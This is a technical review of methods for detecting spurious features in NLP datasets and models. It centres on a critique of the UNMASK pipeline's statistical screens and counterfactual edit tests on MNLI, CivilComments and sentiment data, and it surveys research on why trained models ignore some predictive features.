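| Stage | What happens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches of 40, without labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch, each with a description and a line of Python | 625 |
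| First removal of duplicates | The pipeline drops identical patterns and merges those with very similar descriptions | 395 |
| Code check | Qwen3-32B compares the code with its description and its results on the batch; GPT-4o rewrites faulty code, for up to two rounds | 301 |
| Second removal of duplicates | The pipeline merges patterns that are similar and also occur in largely the same pairs | 172 |
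| Statistical tests and ranking | The pipeline keeps the highest-ranked features whose association with a label also holds in fresh data | 10 |

GPT-4o is given the task but not the labels, so it cannot pick patterns based on whether they match a label. It is instructed to pick patterns that are irrelevant to the task, but no later stage checks that they are.

The last stage splits the pairs into a discovery set (70%) and a validation set (30%). In the discovery set, a feature must pass Fisher's test after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and occur in at least five pairs. It must then be significant again in the validation set, with the same minimum odds ratio. The pipeline drops features that occur in more than 90% of the examples with the associated label, because they may be part of the label's definition. It also drops features if fewer than 35% of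 the examples containing them have that label.

The pipeline scores the remaining features on three equally weighted measures: the log odds ratio, the share of examples with the label that have the feature, and the share of examples with the feature that have the label. It groups features that tend to occur together, keeps the best of each group and returns the top ten.

The "always/every with never/no" pattern ranked first, although it occurs in only 1% of contradictions. Slightly more than half its score comes from the odds ratio, which is based on about six examples. Requiring the association to hold in a second sample reduces the risk that it is due to chance, but doesn't make a rare feature's odds ratio precise.

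The list depends somewhat on which model proposes the features. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, it proposed 597 candidates, including nine of the original top ten. The new top ten included eight of the original ten features, as judged by Qwen3-32B. The two missing features combined words from the premise and the hypothesis.

Richer candidate features can make a large difference. On CivilComments, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, which often do make a comment toxic, and none referred to any of the dataset's eight demographic identities. This simple ranking by association put legitimate features first and missed the ones most in need of correction. UNMASK's ten features covered six of the eight identities, although the pipeline had no access to the identity labels.

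### A screen on the model's predictions

UNMASK next screens the trained model's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava call this step "spurious reliance screening" in the main text and "sufficiency screening" in an appendix. It checks whether the model predicts the label associated with a feature more often for examples that have the feature but a different true label than for examples without the feature. A feature passes if the difference is significant at the 1% level.

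The restriction to examples with a different true label matters because, if contradictions really are more common when "never" is present, even a perfect model predicts "contradiction" more often there. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured the error from ignoring this. They trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical bars, using images in which 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. The model ignored colour, and recolouring a bar changed its predictions by 0.00 on average. Yet its average score for "horizontal" was 0.21 higher for red bars than for green bars.

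A perfect classifier that ignores colour would show almost exactly that gap. With equal numbers of each orientation, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so the expected gap is 0.20. If the comparison included only vertical bars, a perfect classifier would never predict "horizontal" for either colour, and the gap would disappear. UNMASK's screen avoids this error by similarly restricting its comparison.

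The restriction also means that the screen detects misuse of a feature rather than use of it. A model that always interprets "not" correctly depends on the word but makes no excess errors when it is present, so the screen would not select "not". The screen relies on errors, but Ravuru and Srivastava run it on training data, which a model can fit almost perfectly. Held-out examples would better reveal the model's mistakes.

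### How an unused feature can pass

Restricting the true label doesn't control for other features. Suppose a model relies on feature T and ignores feature S, but the two tend to occur together. For example, T might be a negation and S the word "any", as in "didn't have any". Among examples without the label, suppose T is present in 80% of those with S and 10% of those without S. The model wrongly predicts the label for 40% of examples with T and 5% of those without T, whether or not S is present.

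The table works this out for 1,000 examples with S and 1,000 without.

| | With S | Without S |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with T | 800, of which 320 get the label | 100, of which 40 get the label |
| Examples without T | 200, of which 10 get the label | 900, of which 45 get the label |
| Total | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |

S therefore passes easily, though adding or removing S alone would never change a prediction. T is 70 points more common when S is present, and T raises the model's error rate by 35 points. The gap of 24.5 points is the product of these two differences. Whenever both are positive, S will pass if the sample is large enough. With only 100 examples in each column, the test statistic would be about 4.3, well above the 2.3 required at the 1% level.

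More data makes this false positive more likely, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't help, because the difference in error rates is real but wrongly attributed to S.

Comparing examples that match on T would solve the problem. The error rate is 40% among examples with T and 5% among those without it, whether or not S is present. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of comparison on restaurant reviews. Crowd workers had rewritten the reviews to change one aspect at a time, such as the food or the service, so the researchers could measure each change's true effect on BERT's predicted rating. The researchers then tried to estimate the same effects without using the rewritten reviews.

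The difference in average predictions between reviews with good and bad food, for example, was a relatively poor guide. It worked better to find another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compare the two predictions. This matching captured the direction and size of the effects better than nearly all the more elaborate methods. Some of its advantage may come from tailoring the estimate to each review, whereas the difference in averages is the same for all. Matching also requires someone to have identified the other relevant features, and an unknown T would still distort its estimates.

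### Features inside other features

Some features in UNMASK's list can occur only when another does. The code for the top-ranked pattern requires "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. The code for the general hypothesis-negation feature checks for any of 21 words, including those three hypothesis words, so the top-ranked pattern can occur only when the general feature does. The same is true of the pattern that combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis.

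This is an extreme case of the S and T problem, since every example with S also has T. UNMASK's figures imply that about 14% of non-contradiction pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis. Suppose a model over-predicts contradiction after any such word and is unaffected by "always" or "every". The top-ranked pattern would then show a gap 86% as large as the effect of hypothesis negation, and the pattern would pass with enough examples.

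The association in the data may have the same explanation. Five of the six validation pairs with the top-ranked pattern (83%) are contradictions, compared with 53% of pairs with hypothesis negation in general. If the pattern's true rate were also 53%, at least five of six pairs would be contradictions about 14% of the time. The rate for the shorter list of four negation words is 76%, which is even closer to the pattern's. The six pairs therefore give little reason to think that "always" or "every" adds anything.

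UNMASK's redundancy check can't detect this. It groups features whose correlation exceeds 0.7, but a rare feature has a low correlation with a common one even when the rare feature never occurs without the common one. For these two patterns, the reported counts imply a correlation of about 0.13. A direct check would compare pairs that match the pattern with pairs that have the same hypothesis words but no "always", "all" or "every" in the premise.

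The screen on predictions did not remove the redundant patterns either. All ten features passed on MNLI, and all ten on CivilComments, for both BERT and RoBERTa. However, the later tests with edits confirmed only nine of the MNLI features for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

The ten features in each set had already passed a demanding selection for strong associations, so the screen might remove more from a longer list of features with weaker ones. But it provided no information for choosing among these features, and a study that stopped there would have reported that both models relied on all of them.

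### When screening is useful

Screening is much cheaper than testing with edits. The full MNLI run cost $9.54 in language-model fees. Writing and checking edits for just ten features cost $7.12 of that, and proposing and repairing all the candidates cost the other $2.42. The statistical tests used no language model. At the same rate per feature, edits for all 172 distinct candidates would cost about $120, which is affordable, but edits for the 28,000 words in Gardner and colleagues' test would cost about $20,000.

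Screens also use real text, which avoids the problems of editing. An edit that removes a feature may also change a sentence's meaning, style or length, and some features, such as the topic of a long document, are hard to remove at all. However, screens are subject to the confounding described above.

The strongest reason to test the data is that the results can help before anyone trains a model. If crowd workers are writing "never" in most of their contradictions, the organizers can change the instructions during collection. The results also provide a list of features worth testing in every model later trained on the data.

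Ravuru and Srivastava screened RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot responses, without using a model. In the Focus subset, responses of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.39). In the Safety subset, apologetic words such as "sorry" were associated with the preferred response (odds ratio 25.5). The length pattern could be a shortcut worth removing. The apology pattern is harder to judge, because refusing a harmful request is often the right response, and polite refusals usually include an apology.

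## Experiments on why models leave predictive features unused

A feature can pass a strict statistical screen and still have no detectable effect on a trained model. Ravuru and Srivastava found this for some of their MNLI features, more often with RoBERTa than with BERT, and for every feature they tested on sentiment classification. To find out why, researchers have mostly planted features in the data, so that they know how each one relates to the label. The results suggest four main reasons: another feature already fits the training data, the unused feature is harder to extract than other predictive features, it is too rare, or pretraining has made a more reliable feature easy to extract.

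### Another feature already fits the data

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. The adjustments become small once the errors are small, so a feature that the model hasn't learned by then may never gain much weight. This can happen in logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features.

Suppose features A and B both predict the label perfectly. A has the value 3 in positive examples and −3 in negative ones, while B has the values 1 and −1, so A is more prominent. The model calculates a score, s = aA + bB, and gives the positive label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights a and b start at zero. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, gradient descent raises b at a rate of 1 − p and a at a rate of 3(1 − p). The table shows how the gradient on b shrinks as the model improves.

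| Score in favour of the correct label | Probability of the correct label (p) | Gradient on b (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 |

A's weight grows three times as fast as B's and multiplies a value three times as large, so A contributes 90% of the score throughout training. When p reaches 99%, the score is 4.6 and B's weight, b, is 0.46. If B were the only feature, the same amount of training would have raised b to about 2.2.

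Setting B to zero in a training example would then lower p from 99% to 98.4%, while setting A to zero would lower it to 61%. A causal test could easily miss B, even though B predicts the label perfectly. Further training would increase both weights but leave their ratio unchanged.

B gains so little weight because it is redundant. If A were right only 90% of the time, a model using A alone would settle at 90% confidence. The average gradient on b would still be 0.18, half of it from the one example in ten where A is wrong, and the model would learn B. But if B predicted the label only because it tended to occur with A, it would not help correct A's errors, and the average gradient on b would be zero. This may be why the tests detected no effect of the "always/every with never/no" pattern, which cannot occur without a negation word.

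Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analysed the same effect in neural networks. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first weakens the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength. They also trained a network to separate two groups of points on a plane. The network used both coordinates, but when the points were shifted slightly so that a nearly vertical line could separate the groups, it used only the horizontal one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

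Their remedy tests the explanation more directly. It penalises large scores, so the model cannot become so confident from one feature that the gradient on the others vanishes. They tried it on coloured digits like those described earlier, where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time in the test set. Standard training scored 23.7% on this set and the penalty raised the score to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a model trained on greyscale images. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, both colour-trained models scored 9.4%. The penalised model had therefore learned colour too, but also enough about shape to override it. The researchers chose the training settings using the test data, so 68.4% is probably optimistic, but the comparison supports their account of why shape went unused.

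### The feature is harder to extract

Features also differ in how much computation a model needs to extract them. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits containing two features. A network could extract the easy feature from the first 16 digits with a weighted sum. Extracting the hard feature from the other 16 required an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute.

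The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy feature's reliability from 50% to 100%. They then tested each network on data where only one of the features still predicted the label. When the easy feature had barely predicted the label in training, the networks relied on the hard one. By the time the easy feature was 80% reliable, they relied more on the easy one, although the hard feature was still the better predictor.

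Networks also favoured easier features when the features were equally reliable. In pictures where either of two features identified the class perfectly, the trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. Untrained networks showed the same order, which suggests that the preference came partly from the networks' design.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how reliable features were and how easy they were to extract. They generated datasets of 3,200 training examples from two numerical features: a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually less reliable. They made the shortcut easier to extract by multiplying its contribution to the input. Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier might give the shortcut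 some weight, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more.

Linear models showed little of this bias because both features made errors, which gives a linear model a single best combination of weights. Enlarging a feature then only shrinks its weight to compensate. In the logistic regression example, A and B never made an error, so many combinations of weights could separate the labels, and the size of the features determined which one training reached.

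For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

size in the input × distance of each class's average from zero.

The distance is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.84 for one that is right 80% of the time. By this rule, the network favours the less accurate feature once it is about 1.5 times as large as the other. The rule predicts which feature the network favours, but not by how much.

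The same researchers found a similar preference in photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background often matches the type of bird. The bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time, but as they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy.

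A feature's ease of learning is harder to separate from its reliability when researchers measure ease in a model instead of setting it themselves. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label. On the bird photographs, the measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another.

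### The feature is too rare

A rare feature gives a model few opportunities to learn it, even if the feature is perfect evidence for a label. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how large the effect can be. Suppose that every example of a class contains one feature, a fraction λ of them also contain a second, and neither feature occurs outside the class. Training stops when the model gives every example of the class a probability of at least c. The model's probability for a new example with only the second feature is then at most

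1/(1 + ((1 − c)/c)^λ).

With c = 99.99%, the limit is 99% if half the examples contain the second feature, 72% if a tenth do and 52% if a hundredth do. The rare feature gains weight only from the examples that contain it, and the model's errors on those are already small because they all contain the common feature too. More training raises the limit slowly. With λ = 0.1, increasing c from 99% to 99.99% raises it only from 61% to 72%.

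The proof assumes a simplified network and starting weights that don't favour the rare feature. Real classes seldom have one feature that appears in every example and nowhere else. The "always/every" pattern is rare enough for such an effect, but the formula doesn't apply directly because no single word appears in all contradictions.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. A network trained on these images perfectly classified test images altered the same way but scored 43.2% on the originals, below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this to frequency, because brightness identified the animal in every picture, whereas features such as whiskers appeared less often. But brightness is also much easier to extract than whiskers, so although the experiment shows that brightness displaced the other features, it doesn't establish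 that their rarity was the reason.

### How the amount of data changes the preference

Whether a model uses a feature can also depend on how much training data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts, a rule for predicting the labels and the information needed to correct the rule's errors. With N examples, its expected length above an unavoidable minimum is

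L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to state the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example. A simple rule has a low L, and an accurate rule has a low D. Suppose that the rule for a hard but reliable feature takes 2,000 more bits to state than the rule for an easy one, but saves 0.1 bits per example. The hard feature gives the shorter description only above 2,000/0.1 = 20,000 examples.

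More data is not always better, because the most accurate rule on the training data may rely on a feature that changes in other settings. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that also had a colour and a watermark. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable, while shape was reliable but harder to learn. The watermark was highly predictive, but a model had to memorise many patterns specific to each source of images to use it. As the amount of data increased, neural networks changed which of these features they relied on, as the theory predicted. With an intermediate amount of data, a network can therefore learn shape but not yet exploit the watermark.

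Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks on only 256 examples, so the networks might not have favored the easy feature with more data. Likewise, a feature that a model doesn't use may become important when the same model is trained on a larger dataset.

### Pretraining makes a reliable feature easy to read

A preference for easy features can protect a model if the reliable feature is the easy one. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied this by planting two features, a target that always determined the label and a spurious feature that usually accompanied it. To measure how easy each feature was to extract, they trained a classifier to detect it using progressively more data, and added up the bits needed to encode the feature's presence or absence with the classifier's help. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs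 few bits. The target's relative extractability is the spurious feature's total divided by the target's, so it is above 1 when the target is easier to extract.

Their first experiment used 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. At first, this feature occurred only with the target feature, so either one alone predicted the label. The researchers then replaced some sequences with counterexamples that had the spurious feature but not the target feature.

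When the target was the presence of the number 1, its relative extractability was about 1.3, and counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough to eliminate errors. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, its relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

They repeated the test with pretrained language models and 20 pairs of features in English sentences. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave almost perfect performance. The models tended to need a smaller share when the target was relatively easy to extract. The rank correlation between the share needed and the target's relative extractability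 was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

The models learned the target feature without any counterexamples when it was easier to extract than the spurious feature. The spurious feature did not appear to affect their decisions, even though it predicted the label perfectly in the fine-tuning data, so a debiasing method that removed it would have had nothing to correct.

Lovering and colleagues note that their correlations do not show that extractability causes the preference. A stronger test would be to make a feature easier to extract through additional pretraining, then check whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. Differences in pretraining might also explain why RoBERTa did not respond to a negation pattern that BERT used, but the comparison of the two models was not designed to test this.

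### Planted features in text generation

The models in these experiments mostly choose between fixed labels, but later studies have looked for similar preferences in models that write text. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) used Lovering and colleagues' measure to study GPT-2 models trained by rewarding their outputs. Its sentiment tasks ranged from one where the target feature was about five times harder to extract than the spurious feature to one where it was nearly six times easier. As the title indicates, training favoured the easier features.

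*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) adapts the design to large language models, planting spurious features in 10% or 90% of the post-training data. The tasks include mathematics, following instructions and answering questions about documents. In one example, 90% of the preferred answers contain an irrelevant year such as 1947 and the rejected answers contain none. A model could learn to favour answers that contain years rather than answers that are correct.

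In language models, too, several features may help to predict the same token (a word or part of a word). *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a model can reduce its training error by recognising a familiar phrase before it has learned anything about the reasoning behind the phrase. This is the same mechanism as in the logistic regression example. The paper proposes finding examples whose error falls slowly and either including them more often or having a language model rephrase them.

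A model can also rely less on a reliable calculation when it has an easier route to the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained a language model on artificial arithmetic problems with written intermediate steps, using numbers that wrap around at 38. When a particular number in the problem was 0, 2 or 19, it gave a direct clue to the answer. Throughout training, the model skipped steps more on 1,000 problems with this clue than on 1,000 typical problems.

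### When models override cues in the hypothesis

Natural datasets are harder to study because nobody knows all the features they contain. Researchers can look for shortcuts by training a partial-input baseline, a model that is given only part of each example, such as the hypothesis without the premise. High accuracy shows that this part predicts the label, but a model with access to the whole example may not rely on that part alone.

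Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compared models given partial and full inputs. On SNLI, a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses was 70% accurate, while one that saw both sentences was 91% accurate. On δ-SNLI, where a model judges whether an additional sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, accuracy was 65% from the additional sentence alone and 82% from the full input.

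They then selected examples that either the partial-input model or a simple word-counting model labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain shortcuts. They rewrote the context to change the correct label but left the sentence suspected of containing a shortcut unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally followed a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. The new premise put her on the ox in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer to both versions.

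One researcher edited 600 examples by hand, half from each dataset, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended labels. The SNLI half contained 50 examples for each label change. The table shows how often the full-input RoBERTa model predicted the new correct label.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
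| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On δ-SNLI, accuracy was 75% for one direction of change and 76% for the other. The word-counting model scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the edited δ-SNLI examples, both well below guessing. The edits had therefore not introduced obvious words that indicated the new answers.

Srikanth and Rudinger summarise the results as "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy", but the model correctly answered only 21 of the 50 examples (42%) whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The sample is small, but the approximate 95% confidence interval is 29% to 56%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall from 70%. The model may have kept its original answer because of words that usually accompany the neutral label, or the new entailments may have been harder to recognise. The accuracy figures don't distinguish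 between these explanations.

The average across the six SNLI changes is 73%, which is far too high for a model that ignores the premise. But a model can override a cue and still use it. In the logistic regression example, if A and B pointed to different labels, the model would follow A, but B would still lower its confidence slightly. Editing the premise shows whether the model uses the premise, but measuring the effect of a word in the hypothesis requires changing that word.

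### When partial inputs hide a pattern

A weak partial-input baseline can mislead in the opposite direction. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together determined the label.

| Code word in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
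|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label. If the nine combinations are the whole dataset, a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis cannot do better than guessing, but one that sees both can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

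Feng and colleagues then looked for combinations in the real SNLI data. Their BERT model was 70.10% accurate with the hypothesis alone and 88.28% accurate with the full input. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%. They describe this as solving 15% of the "hard" examples, those the hypothesis-only model got wrong. The 15% is the net gain of 4.5 points divided by the original error rate of 29.9%, so the model may have solved more hard examples while getting some easy ones wrong.

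In one case, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, but the model with the extra noun correctly predicted contradiction. The most similar training examples included captions about children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses about children crying. A camera does not rule out crying, so the model probably relied on a pattern in the captions.

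However, the extra noun is not always a shortcut. Another example paired "A boy is playing with toys" with a premise ending in "toy train". The word "train" gives some legitimate support for entailment, although a reader would need the rest of the premise to be sure. The 4.5-point gain therefore comes from both accidental patterns and partial evidence about the scene, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two.

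## Editing inputs to test whether a feature is used

Counts, model errors and partial inputs cannot fully separate a feature from whatever tends to occur with it. Counterfactual edits separate them better, but they nearly always change something besides the feature, and the results depend on how well the test accounts for those other changes.

### How UNMASK makes and checks an edit

UNMASK tests each feature on pairs that have both the feature and its usual label, such as contradictions with a negation word. They come from the 5,000 training pairs in which the pipeline searched for features. Each pair goes through five steps:

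1. GPT-4o rewrites the pair with as small a change as possible. Its instructions list the features to remove and those it must not introduce, and require the label to stay the same. They also forbid replacing a listed word with a near-synonym.
2. The pipeline runs the feature's line of Python on the new pair to check that the feature is gone.
3. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label, and the pipeline accepts the edit only if the labels match.
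4. If the edit fails a check, GPT-4o receives feedback and a list of its earlier attempts, and tries again up to three times.
5. The trained classifier assigns probabilities to both versions, and the pipeline subtracts one from the other.

The change for one pair is

Δp = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair),

where y is the label that usually goes with the feature. A negative value means that removing the feature made the model less confident in that label. (The formula printed in the paper has the edited pair in both terms, which would always give zero.)

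Ravuru and Srivastava average these changes and apply a paired t-test, which compares the average with its standard error. They count a feature as used if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01. Since the correct label stays the same, a perfect model would show no change.

The worked example is about temples in Nepal. In the premise, Hindu and Buddhist temples may both be pagodas, but all the Indian-style stone towers are Hindu and all the white domes are Buddhist. In the hypothesis, neither religion's temples may be pagodas because no one knows the style. GPT-4o removed "all" from the premise and changed the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The edited pair is still a contradiction, but UNMASK's code no longer detects any of the four features it found in the original.

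The code looks for 21 exact words, including "can't" but not "cannot", so it can wrongly report that the negation is gone when the edited text contains "cannot". If a model treats "cannot" like "not", the cue remains and the test underestimates its effect.

The example also shows why one edit can't isolate one feature. All four features depended on the word "no" in the hypothesis, so deleting that word switched them all off. The pipeline then counts the same edit in the results for each feature.

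### Results on MNLI

The table gives BERT's average change over three training runs. Each p-value comes from a single run.

| Feature | Usual label | Pairs | Change for BERT (points) | p, BERT | p, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 106 | −15.0 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 188 | −13.2 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
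| More than 40% of all distinct words are shared | Entailment | 141 | −11.4 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 93 | −11.1 | <0.001 | 0.003 |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 152 | −8.6 | <0.001 | 0.008 |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" in one sentence and "never" in the other | Contradiction | 47 | −10.1 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
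| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | 0.003 | 0.91 |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 75 | −6.7 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

By the pipeline's criteria, BERT uses the first nine features and RoBERTa uses the first six. These classifications were the same in all three training runs of each model.

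Of the nine features, three measure word overlap, five involve negations or absolutes, and one compares lengths, so they are not nine separate cues. When a pair contains several of them, GPT-4o tries to remove them together. The results therefore can't show whether BERT responds to "there is" in the premise as well as to "no" in the hypothesis. An experimenter could test this by removing "there is" and leaving "no" in place.

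Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa immune to the three features that only BERT uses. Comparing the models is informative because both received the same edits, including any unintended changes. The evidence of immunity is strongest for the pattern with "there" or "is", where RoBERTa's average change was close to zero. For the pattern with "and" or "but", RoBERTa's average fall was under 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval could extend to a fall of about 6.6 points, almost exactly BERT's average. RoBERTa may therefore rely on this pattern less than BERT does, or just as much. Comparing the two models' changes pair by pair would better test whether they differ.

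### A null result from 27 pairs

The last feature in the table failed the test on both models despite its odds ratio of 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association does not guarantee that a model uses the feature. But BERT's average fall of 7.4 points was larger than the falls for two features that passed, and the feature failed because the estimate was too uncertain.

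The t-statistic is d√n, where n is the number of pairs and d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. With d = 0.316 and n = 27, t is 1.64, which gives the p-value of 0.11. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 2.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Ravuru and Srivastava report a power of 0.34 and acknowledge that the test is underpowered, but consider the result consistent with BERT not using the feature. That figure matches a test at the 5% level. At the 1% level the pipeline requires, the power is only about 0.15.

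The number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

n = ((z + 0.84)/d)²,

where z is 1.96 for a 5% test and 2.58 for a 1% test. With d = 0.316, this gives 79 and 117 pairs, or about 80 and 120 after a small correction for using a t-test. Finding them should be easy. The pattern occurs in about 1% of contradictions, so all of MNLI should contain more than a thousand examples.

These figures assume that the true effect is as large as the observed one. If it were only 3 points, the smallest effect the pipeline counts, and the changes varied as much from pair to pair, a test at the 1% level would need about 700 pairs. The largest set in the table has 421. Failing the test therefore means only that the experiment has not shown the feature to be used, and it is weaker evidence against use when there are fewer pairs.

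### Sentiment words and insults

The pipeline also found ten features in each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. They were words such as "terrible", "stupid" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the SST-2 features and eight of the IMDB features appeared in enough reviews to be tested, and the test did not show that BERT used any of them. The average change was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB, and no feature reached even the 5% significance level.

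Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct outcome because sentiment words express what the task measures. But that is a reason for a good model to use these words, and it would be surprising if BERT could classify reviews well while ignoring "terrible".

A simpler explanation is that the edit must preserve the label. A review that stays clearly negative after the edit must still contain other evidence that it is negative. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so removing "terrible" usually leaves plenty of other criticism. SST-2 sentences average only 19 tokens, but GPT-4o still has to express the same opinion in other words.

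The logistic regression example from the previous section shows how this can hide a large effect. Suppose each negative word adds 2 to the model's score for "negative". With three such words, the score is 6 and the probability is 99.75%. Removing one lowers the probability to 98.2%, a drop of about 1.5 points, too small to pass UNMASK's threshold. With only one such word, removing it lowers the probability from 88% to 50%, even though the word has the same weight in both cases. Measuring the change in the score instead of the probability would avoid this problem.

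The sentiment result is therefore consistent with either a model that ignores the tested words or one that relies on them along with many others. It also comes from a single training run of one model.

Insults on CivilComments gave the opposite result. When edits removed words such as "idiot" from toxic comments, the probability of "toxic" fell by 66.8 points for BERT and 65.6 for RoBERTa. Insults, like "terrible" in a review, are often legitimate evidence, so the two results differ mainly because of the text that remains after the edit. A toxic comment without its insult may depend on sarcasm or implication, which a small model handles poorly. Some of the fall may reflect BERT's difficulty with the rest of the comment, as well as the weight it gives to the insult.

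Joshi and colleagues argue that relying on a relevant feature is a fault when the model ignores the other words that determine what the feature means. For example, a model might label a review negative whenever "not" appears.

### Label errors and joint removal

UNMASK's edits are meant to keep the label. A reviewer checked 100 edits that the pipeline had accepted and found that 94 did (49 of 50 on CivilComments and 45 of 50 on MNLI). The five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair.

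Even a 10% error rate matters for the MNLI results. Suppose a perfect model gives the original label a probability near 100% before the edit and near 0% when the edit has changed the correct label. If one edit in ten changes the label, the probability falls by about 10 points on average, even though the model uses no shortcut. BERT's falls in the table range from 6.7 to 15 points. The borderline edits probably moved the probability less than this example assumes, but only 50 edits were audited, so the true error rate could be about 3% to 22%.

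RoBERTa provides a partial check for label errors. It is more accurate than BERT, so it should respond at least as strongly when an edit changes the correct label. Its average change for the pattern with "there" or "is" was close to zero, so label errors are unlikely to explain BERT's fall of 6.8 points on the same edits. This check doesn't work for word overlap, because both models responded. On CivilComments, a 2% error rate could account for only about 2 points of falls that range from 24 to 67.

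Automatic label checks can miss such errors. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) compared language models' judgements with those of 90 people on edits meant to change the label. For SNLI, people judged that every sampled edit had changed the label, while the models' estimates ranged from 38% to 86%. A model that misses intended label changes would also accept edits that changed the label by accident. Judges from a different model family that had not been trained on the dataset agreed best with people. UNMASK's combination of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B follows that pattern, but even the best judges differed from people by about 23 points on average.

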